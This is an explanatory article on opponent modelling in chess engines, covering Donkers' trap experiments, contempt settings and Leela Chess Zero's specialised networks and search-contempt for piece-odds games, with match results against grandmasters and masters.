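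In an example from Donkers, a program must choose between two moves. The first guarantees it 7 points, and the second allows the opponent two replies, worth 8 and 6 points to the program. Minimax scores the second move as 6 and therefore selects the first. But if the program's opponent model predicts that the opponent will misjudge the position and choose the reply worth 8, the program plays the second move. It gains a point if the prediction is right and loses a point if the opponent chooses the better reply.

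Donkers tested this method in Browne's two endgames. The losing side had perfect knowledge of the endgame and knew the evaluation function of its opponent, the chess engine Crafty, which played without its endgame database. The losing side could use its model of Crafty only to choose among moves that delayed defeat as long as possible. From the first position, games lasted 37.4 moves on average without the model and between 39.1 and 42.2 with it. From the second, they lasted 40.3 moves without the model, and most versions with it lost significantly sooner.

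The two positions were mirror images after the first move of each game, so the first result is poor evidence of a general benefit. Knowing how an opponent evaluates positions evidently isn't enough to set reliable traps. Donkers concluded that the method was less widely applicable than its inventors had expected.

### Contempt

Chess engines have long had a simpler kind of opponent model, a setting called contempt. In its original form, it changes the value the engine assigns to a draw. An engine normally accepts a draw by repetition when it evaluates its position as slightly worse, but with enough contempt it plays on, because a weaker opponent is likely to make mistakes later.

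Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by self-play. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and a tree search then examines the moves in more depth. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) introduced a form of contempt that adjusts these three chances for a difference in Elo rating. Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* gives the example of setting Leela to assume its opponent is rated 400 points lower and using it to find openings that maximize its winning chances.

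The setting does not change which moves the network suggests, so the search should examine at least 10,000 positions (nodes) for the setting to work as intended. For knight odds, the project first suggested a rating gap of 250 points. By early 2024 it was using 450, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By the usual Elo formula, a player with a 450-point advantage scores about 93 per cent from an equal position.

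These numbers are not careful estimates of anyone's strength. In Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the developers report that the best contempt settings hardly changed with the size of the handicap. They took this to mean that contempt helped mainly by producing reasonable openings and avoiding forced piece exchanges. Exchanges usually help the player with extra material because they leave fewer chances for complications. The grandmaster Sadler writes that in odds games, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, even if it means sacrificing more pawns.

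### A network and a search for odds games

Contempt worked less well as the handicap grew. With a bishop missing, the network evaluated some positions as if the bishop were still on the board and failed to account for weaknesses in its pawns. The developers therefore made a specialised network by training an ordinary Leela network further on knight-odds games between Leela with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The network learned which positions such an opponent finds difficult, so the opponent model is partly in the network. The specialised network also needs to examine fewer nodes to find a reasonable move.

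The simulated opponent still gets stronger as the search examines more nodes, because a growing share of the search goes to the opponent's best replies. With enough search, Leela plays like an ordinary engine instead of choosing moves likely to confuse a person. The developers therefore had to limit the search to about 800 nodes per move at queen odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) solved this by limiting only the opponent's part of the search. In each position where the opponent is to move, the search works normally for a set number of visits, then freezes the proportions in which it has examined the replies. If the limit is ten visits and the search has examined three replies six, three and one times, it continues to sample them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, even if it later finds that the third reply refutes the program's plan. The table gives win rates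 at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More calculation eventually made the results worse with ordinary search, but kept improving them with search-contempt. Joshi doesn't say how strong the opponent was or how many games it played. He also reports that search-contempt gained Leela's odds versions about 150 Elo points against people online.

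### Results against titled players

The odds versions of Leela play on the website Lichess and had played more than a million games by December 2025. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, wrote most of the recent reports, so the figures come largely from the project itself. In the table, "3 + 2" means three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, and the score counts a draw as half a point.

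| Handicap | Time | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 + 10 | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Knight | Blitz | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Nakamura | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| Rook | 3 + 2 | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | 90 + 30 | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 22 of 31 (71%) |
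| Queen for a knight | 3 + 0 or similar | Mostly international masters, 2026 | Over 86% of about 300 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 + 1 | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Kaufman adds in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match at full queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz.

The Jerusalem event was the strictest test because the players met at a club, which ruled out cheating, and could win prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the players at rook odds had an average rating of 2,166 and that Leela had a performance rating of 2,321. Against titled players, its performance rating was 2,417, about the level of an international master. It played blitz against up to 12 people at once. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by the engine Stockfish, and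 some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

Leela won most of these games through complicated tactics that the players could probably have solved with more time. Its performance rating at rook odds was 2,909 in blitz against the top grandmasters, nearly 600 points higher than in the slower games in Jerusalem. People are usually estimated to play about 500 points better in slow chess than in blitz, and Kaufman suggests that odds widen this gap. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference falls to 492 points if we count only the titled players in Jerusalem, who were closer in strength to the grandmasters.

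The latest results come from a challenge in early 2026, in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong won it, despite a losing record on his first day. No one else who played at 3 + 1 broke even. Leela often played for closed positions in which the opponent could hardly make progress without giving back material, and wins against it took more than 70 moves on average.

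Kaufman estimates that in slow games, rook odds are fair for an international master rated about 2,400, and knight odds for a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600.

### How much comes from exploitation?

Nobody has published matches in which the same people played both ordinary Leela and an odds version, so the overall effect of exploitation has not been isolated. Marcogio9 compares Leela's 83 per cent score against Lenderman with the 33 per cent that Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine, scored in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. But both the engine and the opponents were different.

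Joshi's comparison is the most informative because only the search changed. It shows that assuming weaker replies helps a great deal at queen odds, but it does not measure what contempt and the specialised network had already contributed. General improvements also matter. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that a larger network introduced for queen odds in December 2025 gained about 50 Elo points against other programs.

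The program also doesn't adapt to individuals. According to the Jerusalem report, Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50 per cent at the given handicap. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, although Leela might well have beaten them, while stronger players play on. This helps to explain why Leela's performance rating was higher against titled players.

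### Why the risk is small

In poker, a program that exploits its opponent may earn less than the value of the game. In a lost chess position, the value is −1, the worst possible result, so every strategy for the losing side has zero exploitability. The program can therefore play a full best response to its opponent model from the first move, without first collecting gifts. If the model is wrong, the program can still miss draws or wins against real people, but its guaranteed result stays the same.

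This changes as soon as the human makes a serious mistake. If the position is now a draw, a gamble can turn it back into a loss. Joshi gives an example from a game of ordinary chess in which Leela played itself using search-contempt. The position was balanced, but the search froze the opponent's replies after five visits and chose a pawn move that looked slightly favourable. A deeper search rated the resulting position at −0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to a certain loss. Leela's developers have since made the search at rook odds examine more nodes once the position is no longer lost.
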